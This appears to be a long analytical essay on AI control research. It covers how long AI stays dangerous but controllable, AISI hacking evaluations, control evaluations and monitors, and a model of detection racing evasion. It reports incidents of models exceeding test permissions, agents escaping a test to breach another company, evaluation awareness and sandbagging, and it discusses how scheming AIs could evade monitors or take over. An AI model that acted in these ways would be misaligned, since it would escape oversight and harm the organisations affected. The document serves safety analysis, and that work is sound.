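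So even if the sceptics are right about alignment, there could still be a period when AIs are dangerous and controllable but not much help in solving it. People might use the time for something else, such as an agreement to stop, though the sceptics do not think such benefits justify letting companies carry on. Separately, they suspect that an AI able to solve alignment could also escape a careful company's control, but they left the details for later when they made their argument in October 2025.

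### A test of hacking skill

Hacking is the problem area researchers can measure best. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that two OpenAI models compromised AISI's hardest simulated computer network without human help in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model never succeeded.

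The network imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately weak route for models to find.

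| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network. In AISI's tests, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

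Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The network had automated security controls but no security team to monitor and respond. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials or internet connection. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than this test required.

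These conditions affect the argument about control differently from the question of whether a criminal could use the model to rob a company. The missing safeguards limit the help a model gives to people who ask it to hack something. A scheming AI would act on its own initiative, so training it to refuse such requests might not restrain it at all. The setup error even makes the test more relevant in one respect, because a company's own AI also starts inside the network, usually with more permissions than these models had.

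A more serious limitation is that the AISI test had no defenders. Control depends largely on monitoring, and the test does not show whether the models could have evaded it. Redwood describes an ordinary test of dangerous capabilities as a control evaluation in which the developer uses no safeguards, and the AISI test is close to that. It helps to establish when models become dangerous, but not when they become uncontrollable.

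It also does not show wildly superhuman hacking in Redwood's sense. AISI did see something new, since both successful models did original security research and built their own tools. But Redwood's standard requires a model to do what an expert team could not do or understand even given months, and AISI did not test that. Some press coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months of construction, but Thesis9 points out that this compares solving the test with building it.

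The low price and perfect record may matter more than exceptional skill. At the median cost per run, a thousand runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to $168,000. A large number of tireless hackers with only professional-level skill could badly damage a company that takes no precautions, even if a careful company could follow everything they did.

Another evaluation found less even results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not break into any that were fully hardened.

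That last finding is in slight tension with OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its own results support the rating. The most likely explanation for the tension is that people use "hardened" for quite different levels of protection. An AI company can therefore take some comfort from Irregular's finding only if its own systems are well protected.

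The flat evasion score is good news for control, and it outweighs the bad news from the attack scores because a scheming AI has to avoid being caught. But this result comes from only one comparison between two models, and a test of evading ordinary security tools may not predict how well a model would evade monitors that read its work. An AI that succeeds about half the time can also still do harm, so a company has to make sure that even a few successes cannot add up to a catastrophe.

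### Has the window opened?

Anthropic's assessments of its own models look more reassuring. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Anthropic had previously rated it "very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again rated the risk "low", Help Net Security reported that month.

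Real incidents justified the change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A search of roughly 481 million records of model activity found no others as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test of Claude Mythos 5 that was deliberately connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

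A "low" rating is compatible with a successful attack on a hardened network, because the two are evidence about different things. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the rating by saying that the models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do harm unnoticed. It also says it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to discover. If a model did have this flaw, the company thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

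Anthropic's wording is weakest on control. The company is more confident that its models are not consistently disloyal than that it could stop one that was. Its rating could therefore stay low after the dangerous but controllable period had begun, if the model was very probably well disposed. Only the claim about covert capabilities bears directly on whether a company without control measures would be in danger. If that claim is right, the models may still lack something they would need for a takeover, however well they hack.

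It is hard for outsiders to judge how far to trust that claim. Anthropic lists two limitations in its report: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent research group METR, assesses the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

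The models also increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2, in which the model's internal activity suggested in 43% of audit records that it thought it was being tested and let this affect a choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much, or in which direction, this changes the model's behaviour. The model might be more careful only when it thinks somebody is watching, which would weaken the evidence that it is loyal. A model could also hide some of its abilities by choosing to do badly in a test.

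The most useful way to ask whether the window has opened is to imagine that a leading AI company removed all its precautions and every copy of its best model tried to take over. The copies could probably break into many of the company's systems. They would then have to keep control of the computers while people tried to cut them off. They would also have to obtain more computing power and money, and overcome governments that had noticed. No published test covers all of these stages. Tests in which a model compromises a small network with no active defenders are evidence only about the first stage, and the later ones may be much harder.

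AIs' limited ability to do research supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model remains far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. An AI that cannot yet run a research programme might also have trouble running a takeover. But the skills are not identical, and enough copies of the AI could partly make up for each one's weakness.

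The evidence as a whole suggests that the best models are near the start of the period when AI is dangerous but still controllable. They may already have entered it if danger is measured against a company that takes no precautions. They are less likely to have reached the later point at which an AI could take over despite ordinary corporate security. Limited hacking ability was once an obvious obstacle to a takeover, but it is now the smallest one.

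Nobody can directly observe when AI becomes dangerous, because developers do not run their best models unguarded. OpenAI says it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its written reasoning, and runs an alignment evaluation that can block the model before internal use. If no takeover occurs at such a company, people cannot tell whether the model was unable to attempt one, unwilling, or deterred. Developers therefore have good reason to act somewhat early as if the dangerous period has begun. Doing so wastes some effort, but a developer who waits for proof may get it from a successful attack.

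### What happens when one skill runs ahead

Redwood expected useful AIs to be dangerous, and hoped that their hacking ability would grow roughly in line with their general ability. By late 2026, hacking ability seems to have grown faster, at least by the companies' own measures. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. Even a doubling would be far below Redwood's rough threshold for a transformatively useful AI, a speed-up of perhaps thirtyfold. The comparison is loose because the cyber rating and the development figure are for different companies' models.

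AIs in the first part of the window may therefore be unable to do much of the work people want the time for. That period would suit preparation better than automated safety research. Developers could use it to install safeguards and learn how their models behave, and AIs that are good at hacking could help find flaws in software before others exploit them. This job is already on Karnofsky's list and is useful, but patching software does little to show whether the next model is loyal.

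Uneven progress can also end the window sooner, because monitors and access controls are software that an AI could hack. In the earlier illustration, a company could control an AI of up to 225 points. If most of the AI's abilities were at 210 but its hacking was at 240, its average could be below the limit even though it might be able to defeat the controls. Uneven progress can instead widen the window. An AI that got much better at breaking into systems but no better at hiding would be more dangerous to a careless company without being much harder for a careful one to catch. Irregular's scores for GPT-6 Astra fit this second pattern, so later measurements of evasion are more important than another perfect score for attack.

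Redwood's reason for expecting balance now looks weaker. It depended on developers not training AIs far more heavily on dangerous tasks than on others, but some customers want AIs that are good at hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity to apply for the version with fewer restrictions, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI offers something similar to approved security users. These customers mostly want to defend themselves, and a company can serve them without training specifically for attack. Programming ability, which every developer wants, brings a good deal of hacking ability with it. Redwood may have been right that safety work does not require AIs with extraordinary hacking skill, and still have underestimated how soon companies would build them for other reasons.

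Large steps in capability between models add to the difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt on the AISI network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The true gap may be smaller, since AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Even so, a company that trusted only Sol would be using it to monitor a model that can do things Sol cannot. The monitoring could still work, because recognising an attack can be easier than inventing one. But a few steps this large between one set of tests and the next could take a developer through much of the period when AI is dangerous but still controllable.

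Skill at manipulating research is harder to detect than skill at hacking, because there is no test for it as clear as whether a model gets into a network. A model that was unusually good at making false results look convincing might seem to be a good researcher, and the people best placed to notice the deception would be the ones it had convinced. If this skill advanced faster than other skills, as hacking has, a company could lose control of its safety research while all its computers remained secure.

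## How far can control research raise the level at which a takeover succeeds?

A new safeguard lengthens the window only if it stops an AI that would have beaten the existing safeguards. Redwood Research has argued since 2024 that developers can build such safeguards for the first transformatively useful AIs and can find out whether they work. It also accepts that there is a limit to how capable an AI these safeguards can stop. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree widely about how much safeguards can improve before reaching that limit, and about how many researchers should work on improving them.

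### How a company would test its safeguards

In a control evaluation, the developer first sorts its models into those it trusts and those that might be scheming. In 2024, Redwood Research knew of only one dependable way to rule out scheming without a research breakthrough, which was to show that the model was too weak to scheme. A red team then looks for ways an untrusted model could cause a disaster despite the planned safeguards, and trains the model to carry them out. The developer estimates how often these attacks would succeed. If they would almost never succeed, the safeguards should hold whether or not the model is scheming.

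This works only if the red team is at least as good at devising attacks as the model. Redwood expected that to be true for early useful AIs, since the team has AI help as well as the time, information and practice that a scheming AI lacks. Models in 2024 could do little long reasoning except in text their developer could read, so they could hardly work out an elaborate attack unnoticed. The developer must also be sure that the model is not hiding its abilities during the test. Redwood thought this was manageable, because it is difficult for a model to deliberately fail to learn an attack when it has little time to reason about how to fail.

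Redwood leaves some promising safeguards out of the score. A detector that reads a model's internal activity might recognise planned sabotage, but a red team could easily build a model on which it fails, and researchers do not know how to show that it would work any better on a model that came to scheme without being built to. Redwood therefore counts only safeguards that rely on what the AI is unable to do. A company can still use the detector, and doing so may well make it safer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that improving, evaluating and deploying such tools at Anthropic has become more urgent because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

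Because a control evaluation produces an estimate of risk, a developer can find a weakness, fix it and run the evaluation again. The developer can run it on the model and tasks it plans to use, and so decide how much freedom to give the model on each task.

Success in today's experiments may not carry over to real use. A real schemer might choose a strategy unlike anything the red team thought of. Later models may also use different tools, or keep learning while they work, which could make it easier for copies to cooperate. One answer from within the field is that researchers can repeat the experiments on the real system when it matters, and that much of the present work prepares them to do so. That is a good answer if a company has trained staff and some time to spare at that point. It also suggests that a team practised in finding weaknesses may stay useful for longer than any particular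 safeguard.

### What a good result is worth, and what it costs

Even a well-run evaluation may miss an attack or fail to draw out what the model can do. For this reason, Redwood guessed in 2024 that if an evaluation measured the risk from a scheming AI at under 1%, the real risk would probably be 5% to 20%. If the AI had a 10% chance of scheming, the overall risk would then be 0.5% to 2%, rather than the under 0.1% that the evaluation suggested.

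On these figures, most of the remaining risk comes from errors in the evaluation. A company could strengthen its safeguards against every attack its red team had found, lower the estimate from 1% to 0.1%, and leave the real risk almost unchanged. Further research would then have to improve the search for attacks as well as the defences. The figures are only a judgement, which nobody can check without real schemers to test. The gap between the estimated and real risk should shrink with practice but grow as models become more capable, since they are more likely to see an attack that people have overlooked.

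The estimate of the resources control requires is just as rough. Redwood thought controlling a model like GPT-4 would take few resources and probably be much easier than protecting the model's weights from thieves or disloyal staff. Redwood also guessed that control takes 10% of resources. If output is proportional to resources, a company whose speed AI had doubled and that used this share for control would still work 1.8 times as fast as it would with the AI switched off, but 10% slower than a rival that has the same AI and devotes nothing to control.

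The cost of control should rise as AIs become more capable, because people have to check more of the AIs' work and withhold more permissions. A company that accepts an added cost of 20% can therefore control a more capable AI than one that accepts only 2%, even if both know the same research.

### The gap between the overseers and the AI

Control research can raise this level only so far because overseers who are both capable and trustworthy are scarce. A company can trust most of its people and some of its weaker AIs. If its strongest model gets too far ahead of them, they cannot tell whether its work is safe, and the red team can no longer judge what it might do. People also have limited time to review the work, and in Redwood's first experiments they could check only 2% of the code that the untrusted model wrote.

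*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) centres on the same difficulty, that an advanced AI might use strategies people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. Oversight may also be too expensive to apply to enough actions, or too slow to interrupt a harmful one. A company can reduce both the cost and the delay by having AIs do more of the checking, but then it has to know which AIs to trust.

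As a rough approximation:

*highest controllable capability = capability of the best trusted overseer + gap that the safeguards can bridge*

The 225-point limit in the earlier example might consist of a trusted monitor at 190 points and safeguards that can bridge a further 35. Control research raises the limit by widening the gap that safeguards can bridge. Alignment research can raise it too, because a developer who can show that a stronger model is not scheming can use that model as the trusted monitor.

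By late 2026 developers had started to narrow the gap in a riskier way. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors have become the main form of oversight for agents that companies use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor can understand what the agent is doing, but the developer may have no better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the agent. A weaker, older model is easier to trust but may not understand the agent's actions. monika_j and Hobbhahn think a developer should have to show outside evaluators that its monitors are trustworthy, cover all internal use, and would notice an agent running without permission.

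Carlsmith thinks effective oversight of superintelligence would probably require superhuman intellectual work. People might obtain that work step by step from AIs they have reason to trust, but relying on untrusted AIs for it seems to him "extremely dicey". He concludes that restricting what AIs can do is most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and that people will probably need a mature science of shaping AIs' motives by the time they build superintelligence.

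### Does the opponent outgrow the safeguards?

A critic of the safety field's priorities has argued that the window is narrow and ends early, and that more control research would not change either fact by much. The argument assumes a misaligned AI. Taking over the world is a hard problem made up of many smaller ones that the AI would never have trained to solve, so even the weakest AI that could get past ordinary precautions would be very capable. Basic control methods would delay a takeover by raising the level it requires (from 200 to 225 points in the earlier example), but any further method would have to work against an AI above that level that is trying to defeat it.

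On this view, alignment researchers have an easier problem than control researchers, because training data and learning algorithms don't look for flaws in a plan as an AI might. More capable AIs may need better data or new algorithms, but the critic expects this difficulty to grow more slowly than the AIs' abilities. Most safety researchers think that aligning a superintelligence, however hard, is more feasible than controlling one. The critic takes this as a sign that alignment methods generally keep working at higher levels of capability.

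The claim that the window ends early matters because more capable AIs are more useful for safety research. If control fails soon after AIs become dangerous, the AIs that could help most with that research will arrive too late to be controlled. The critic expects AIs to be fairly good at the skills that defeat safeguards, and expects alignment to last longer. Language models first learn by imitating human text, and it may take a lot of later trial-and-error training to remove the relatively benign habits they pick up that way.

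Control might keep pace if its tools improved along with the AIs. Stronger monitors are the obvious option, but they may collude with the AI they are watching, and a developer still has to establish which ones are trustworthy. AIs may also invent better control methods. The critic gives a 55% chance that they will be relatively better at this than at inventing alignment methods, which is too close to even to affect the conclusion. Limiting an AI's permissions is more promising because nobody has to outwit the AI as it acts, and the critic concedes that this counts in control's favour.

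Training may act as an opponent to alignment, because it persistently strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including deception if deception scores well. The critic thinks people exaggerate this comparison. Another researcher drew the opposite conclusion from it, and argued that people who monitor a model without training it against the monitor have only the model to contend with, while people who train a model to be aligned must contend with the training process itself. If that is right, and alignment is not easy, control will keep working for some time after alignment methods fail.

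One researcher replied that the critic had underestimated how hard a company can make it for AIs to undermine control. The researcher argued that AIs become much more dangerous once they can run copies of themselves inside the company without supervision, because they then have time to settle on goals and plan together. Preventing this seemed reasonably tractable to the researcher. When the critic asked why it should be easier than stopping any other attack, the researcher answered that it isn't especially, but that control is powerful in general when a company keeps AIs from thinking in secret and examines suspicious actions before allowing them. This exchange mostly restates the disagreement, though it does identify unsupervised copies as a specific problem for researchers to prevent and test for.

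Another objection was that the critic had misplaced the lower edge of the window, because safeguards can stop weaker AIs from sabotaging the work that will shape their successors. Control methods can also help with AIs that are merely unreliable. If a model cheated on 10% of difficult research tasks and monitoring cut this to 2%, the research would be better even if the model was incapable of a takeover. Neither benefit raises the takeover threshold, but someone deciding whether to fund control research should count both.

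The critic also estimated how many people do each kind of work:

| Who is counted | All technical safety researchers | Control | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at established organisations | 750 | 40 | 180 |
| The same, plus independent researchers, fellows and university groups | 1,500 | 100 | 300 |

On these figures, three to four and a half people work on alignment for each person working on control. The critic would like about eight, with the extra alignment researchers coming from other fields, such as interpretability, and not from control. The critic judges that additional control work does roughly a quarter as much good as additional alignment work, after some allowance for how few people work on control and how soon they may run out of good ideas.

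One of the critic's opponents suggested a ratio of three or four to one between alignment and control work aimed at the same range of AI capability, which is close to the present ratio. The researcher also pointed out that AI companies already have commercial reasons to make their models better behaved, so people outside the companies should lean further towards control. The critic had not allowed for this. If the companies did half of all the work and split it sixteen to one, outsiders would need a ratio of only about five to one to make the overall ratio eight to one.

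Some earlier recommendations were far more favourable to control. In 2024 Redwood thought control deserved at least about as much investment as alignment, and *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* put the best split among its readers at close to 50/50. The critic doesn't consider an error of a factor of two serious, and so has little practical disagreement with someone who prefers four to one in favour of alignment, but does disagree in practice with someone who prefers one to one.

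None of these ratios comes from measuring how far a researcher's work moves the threshold. The 25 points that basic methods add are the critic's illustration, and a different guess could give a wider window. The argument still gives a good reason to expect diminishing returns, because the last safeguards have to stop the strongest AIs. It is a much weaker case against putting well-understood safeguards into companies that lack them, or against preparing to test those safeguards on the next model.

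### A model of the race between detection and evasion

EleutherAI tried to work out mathematically whether detection can keep up. Its plain-language guide, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, compares monitoring to a lamp and evasion to fog. People and cooperative AIs build bigger lamps, while uncooperative AIs thicken the fog. Automation also thickens it, because larger and more complicated systems are harder to inspect even when no AI in them is trying to evade detection.

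The model's central quantity, *q*, is the uncooperative share of AI labour. Human labour matters at first but fades as automation grows. Without it, the main equations are

$$q' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F}-q\right), \qquad F_u=(1-O_{\text{fix}})\,[\,k(1-q)+rq\,]$$

Here *F* is all newly produced AI labour and *F*<sub>u</sub> is the uncooperative part of it. Cooperative AIs accidentally produce uncooperative labour at the "leakage" rate *k*, and existing uncooperative AIs reproduce themselves at a rate *r*, measured relative to cooperative ones. People and cooperative AIs intercept a fraction *O*<sub>fix</sub> of the uncooperative labour from both sources. The constant *γ* describes how quickly new models replace old ones, and *q′* is the change in *q* as automation grows. Because the model measures change against automation instead of time, faster AI progress takes it along the same path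 in less time.

The fraction that people intercept depends on three accumulated stocks:

$$O_{\text{fix}}=\frac{s}{b+s+e}$$

Misbehaviour counts towards *s* if people have found and fixed it, towards *b* if they have found it but not fixed it, and towards *e* if they have not found it. Finding a problem doesn't reduce uncooperative labour until somebody fixes it.

EleutherAI's central estimates are that people detect half of today's misbehaviour and have fixed a little over half of what they detect, so about 72% of new uncooperative labour gets through. Without evasion, those proportions would stay constant and the uncooperative share in the model would settle at roughly 16%, already above EleutherAI's 10% danger line. But the model's uncooperative AIs spend some of their effort on evasion, which lowers the fraction of misbehaviour that people detect to about a third and raises the uncooperative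 share to the 25% mentioned earlier.

Four assumptions can each bring the result back under the line:

| Assumption | Central estimate | Change needed to stay under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI work | about 6% | half as much |
| Reproduction of uncooperative work compared with cooperative work | equal | 30% weaker |
| Evasion compared with monitoring | evasion twice as effective | three times as much monitoring |
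| Time to remove half of a known kind of misbehaviour | four months | repairs six times as fast |

A small change in the other direction, with uncooperative work reproducing itself only 3–4% more effectively, would tip the model into a complete takeover. Even extremely fast repairs would leave the uncooperative share at about 8%, made up of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges, 35% of the resulting futures stayed under the danger line. This fell to between 20% and 29% when leakage and reproduction could fluctuate over time, because a bad spell can become permanent and good spells do not make up for it.

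The table is relevant to how researchers should be divided between alignment and control. Alignment research mostly corresponds to reducing leakage, and control research mostly to improving monitoring. Halving leakage has about the same effect as tripling monitoring, but EleutherAI could not estimate how much investment halving leakage would take, because its evidence on the productivity of safety work comes from finding and fixing known problems. The model therefore can't be used to determine which is the better investment. It does suggest roughly tripling investment in safety overall, though EleutherAI calls that figure crude.

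The model also leaves out much of what makes control distinctive. It lets people suppress only misbehaviour they have observed, whereas a company that limits an AI's permissions also restrains an AI it has never caught. This simplification understates the benefits of control. The model also assumes that people never correct a cooperative AI by mistake, so it leaves out the useful work that safeguards waste and makes control look better than it is.

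There is little evidence for the model's inputs. EleutherAI had no strong reason to assume that evasion is twice as effective as monitoring, and would not rule out its being ten times as effective. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%, and the race would be much less alarming. Researchers could learn more from tracing how misbehaviour passes from one generation of AI models to the next than from refining the equations.

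One of the model's predictions is that newer tests should find more misbehaviour in the same old AI system. Scores that Anthropic published for successive versions of its tests tend to show this, which gives the prediction some support. The result is encouraging because it means testing has improved, but it also means the earlier tests missed some misbehaviour, as Redwood expected of control evaluations. EleutherAI wants companies to preserve old AI systems, along with the tools and tasks they worked with, so that researchers can estimate how much today's tests are missing.

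### What companies have adopted

Methods for controlling AI spread quickly in the year before the field's conference in April 2026. *ControlConf 2026* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gained a mode in which a model decides whether to permit each action, so the user doesn't have to approve every command. Anthropic and Meta began publishing tests of whether an agent can complete a harmful side task without its monitor noticing. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with considerable access to its staff. By November, OpenAI also had a pilot for evaluators who work inside the company, as monika_j and Hobbhahn describe.

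It is hard to say how much of this raised the threshold above where it would have been anyway. Approving every command is tedious, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to automate approval even if nobody had published a paper on scheming. The tests for hidden sabotage can be attributed more clearly to control research, because ordinary customers do not ask for such tests and their design closely follows the field's ideas about what to measure.

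Speakers at the conference worried that today's techniques may not keep working. Much current misbehaviour has nothing to do with scheming, so methods that work against it may be of little use against a scheming model. Aryan Bhatt warned that many techniques would need substantial changes, or become useless, if developers could no longer learn from a model's written reasoning or if models kept learning during use. Bowen Baker of OpenAI called the ability to monitor models fragile, and his team is releasing tests to track it. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for AISI that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

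The takeover threshold can therefore fall even if the safeguards stay the same. A new model that does more of its thinking out of sight is harder to control than an older one of equal ability, and it also weakens Redwood's argument that a red team can out-think the AI. Some future research may only restore protection that companies used to have. This would still add time, because the threshold would otherwise be lower, but the threshold would not appear to have risen.

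The conference's opening talk raised the possibility that the bottleneck is AI companies' willingness to give up some capability for safety, rather than a lack of techniques. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the monitoring it now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledges that in its own incidents it had been relying largely on one layer of defence where it needed several.

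In these cases, companies did not use methods that were available to them, but not necessarily because they were unwilling to accept the expense or delay. A company in a hurry may not notice that a test environment needs the same protection as a product. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it strengthened its defences, so it was willing to accept some delay once the danger was obvious. OpenAI's estimate also calls for some caution because it concerns the company's own tool, and Henry points out that a monitor of written reasoning relies on what the agent chooses to write.

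The hypothesis is more convincing for the AIs of 2026 than for later ones. Companies can currently gain a lot by running known safeguards everywhere and letting outsiders try to break them, and research that makes those safeguards cheaper would help most where managers are reluctant to use them. But even if a company did all of this, its best model would still be more capable than its trusted overseers. As that gap grows, even a very willing company will need methods that do not yet exist.

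## How long would the window last in months or years?

In 2024 Redwood Research considered the time between the first controllable, transformatively useful AIs and the first uncontrollable one. It thought this period was reasonably likely to be too short if companies developed AI as fast as possible, perhaps six months or a year. It also thought developers could plausibly delay building an uncontrollable AI for at least several years. The hacking tests of late 2026 suggest that AIs become dangerous before they become transformatively useful, so the whole window could be somewhat longer than the period Redwood considered. But the extra time would come at the beginning, when AIs can do the least safety work.

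How long the leading developers can hold off building uncontrollable AI depends on how far behind everyone else is. Redwood expected that, by default, one to three years would pass between a fairly small number of leaders reaching transformatively useful AI and anyone else creating a large risk. The leaders would have most of that time if they all kept their AIs under control and stopped short of building uncontrollable ones. On these figures, a developer that never slows down has about a year at most, and any further time depends on the leaders choosing to wait.

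### Is a year enough?

Redwood's example, in which a company needs three months of setup and 30 years of unaided research, gives a rough answer. The total time is

$$T = S + \frac{R}{a}$$

where *S* is the setup time, *R* is the research time without AI, and *a* is the factor by which AI speeds up the research. A thirtyfold speed-up gives the 15 months mentioned earlier. Raising it to 300-fold saves almost eleven of them, but going on to 3,000-fold saves only about one more. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

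The same formula gives the speed-up a company would need in order to finish within a given time:

| Time available | Speed-up needed with three months of setup | Speed-up needed if the safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 120 times | 60 times |
| 1 year | 40 times | 30 times |
| 3 years | 11 times | 10 times |

Preparing the safeguards in advance halves the necessary speed-up for a company that has six months, but makes little difference to one that has three years. Early preparation is therefore most valuable if AI advances quickly.

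Nobody has measured either the 30 years or the three months. Today's AIs also speed up research by far less than thirtyfold. A twofold speed-up is closer to the latest evidence, and at that rate the research would take 15 years. A company would have to do most of this work with the AIs that arrive late in the window, when capability is probably rising fastest.

### Forecasts of when the critical AIs will arrive

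*ControlConf 2026* reports that several speakers at the control field's April 2026 conference planned around dates from a mathematical model of AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an automated coder by mid-2028, a superintelligent AI researcher by early 2029 and superintelligence by mid-2029. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

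These dates are 25th-percentile estimates, so the model gives each milestone a one-in-four chance of arriving by its date. The speakers were preparing for a fairly early arrival, as people who work on safety probably should. But individual forecasters already expected AI to arrive sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the conference's early date was his median.

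The conference's timeline puts superintelligence a year after the automated coder, which only weakly supports Redwood's guess because neither milestone is a takeover threshold. The one-year gap is also the difference between two 25th-percentile dates. That doesn't give the 25th percentile of the time between the milestones, since the futures in which an automated coder arrives early need not be the ones in which superintelligence follows quickly.

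The group revised its forecasts in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

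$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That points to about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would move the date up to around November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the slower figure partly out of deference to other researchers, and employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

The August revision also slowed progress in the later stages of the model. A company that invents a better training method has to train a new AI before it can benefit, and the earlier version had left this delay out. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, went further. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between an automated coder and an AI that outperforms top experts, to allow for delays that simple models leave out. Such delays would lengthen the window for control without anyone deciding to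 slow down.

By November the forecast timelines were much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

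Forecasts that move by a year or more in three months are not a firm basis for planning. They are also forecasts of dates, and an earlier date doesn't necessarily mean a shorter window. Still, if the window has opened by the end of 2026 and AIs overtake top experts in nearly everything by the end of 2027, a company moving at full speed would have roughly a year before its best AI became very hard to control. Redwood's guess of six months to a year still looks reasonable, though these estimates all rely on similar assumptions about how AI will speed up AI research.

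### How fast is development moving?

The main reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

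Both figures are uncertain. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the evidence, although METR was free to share its overall conclusions.

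The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. In a model he takes from Ryan Greenblatt,

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

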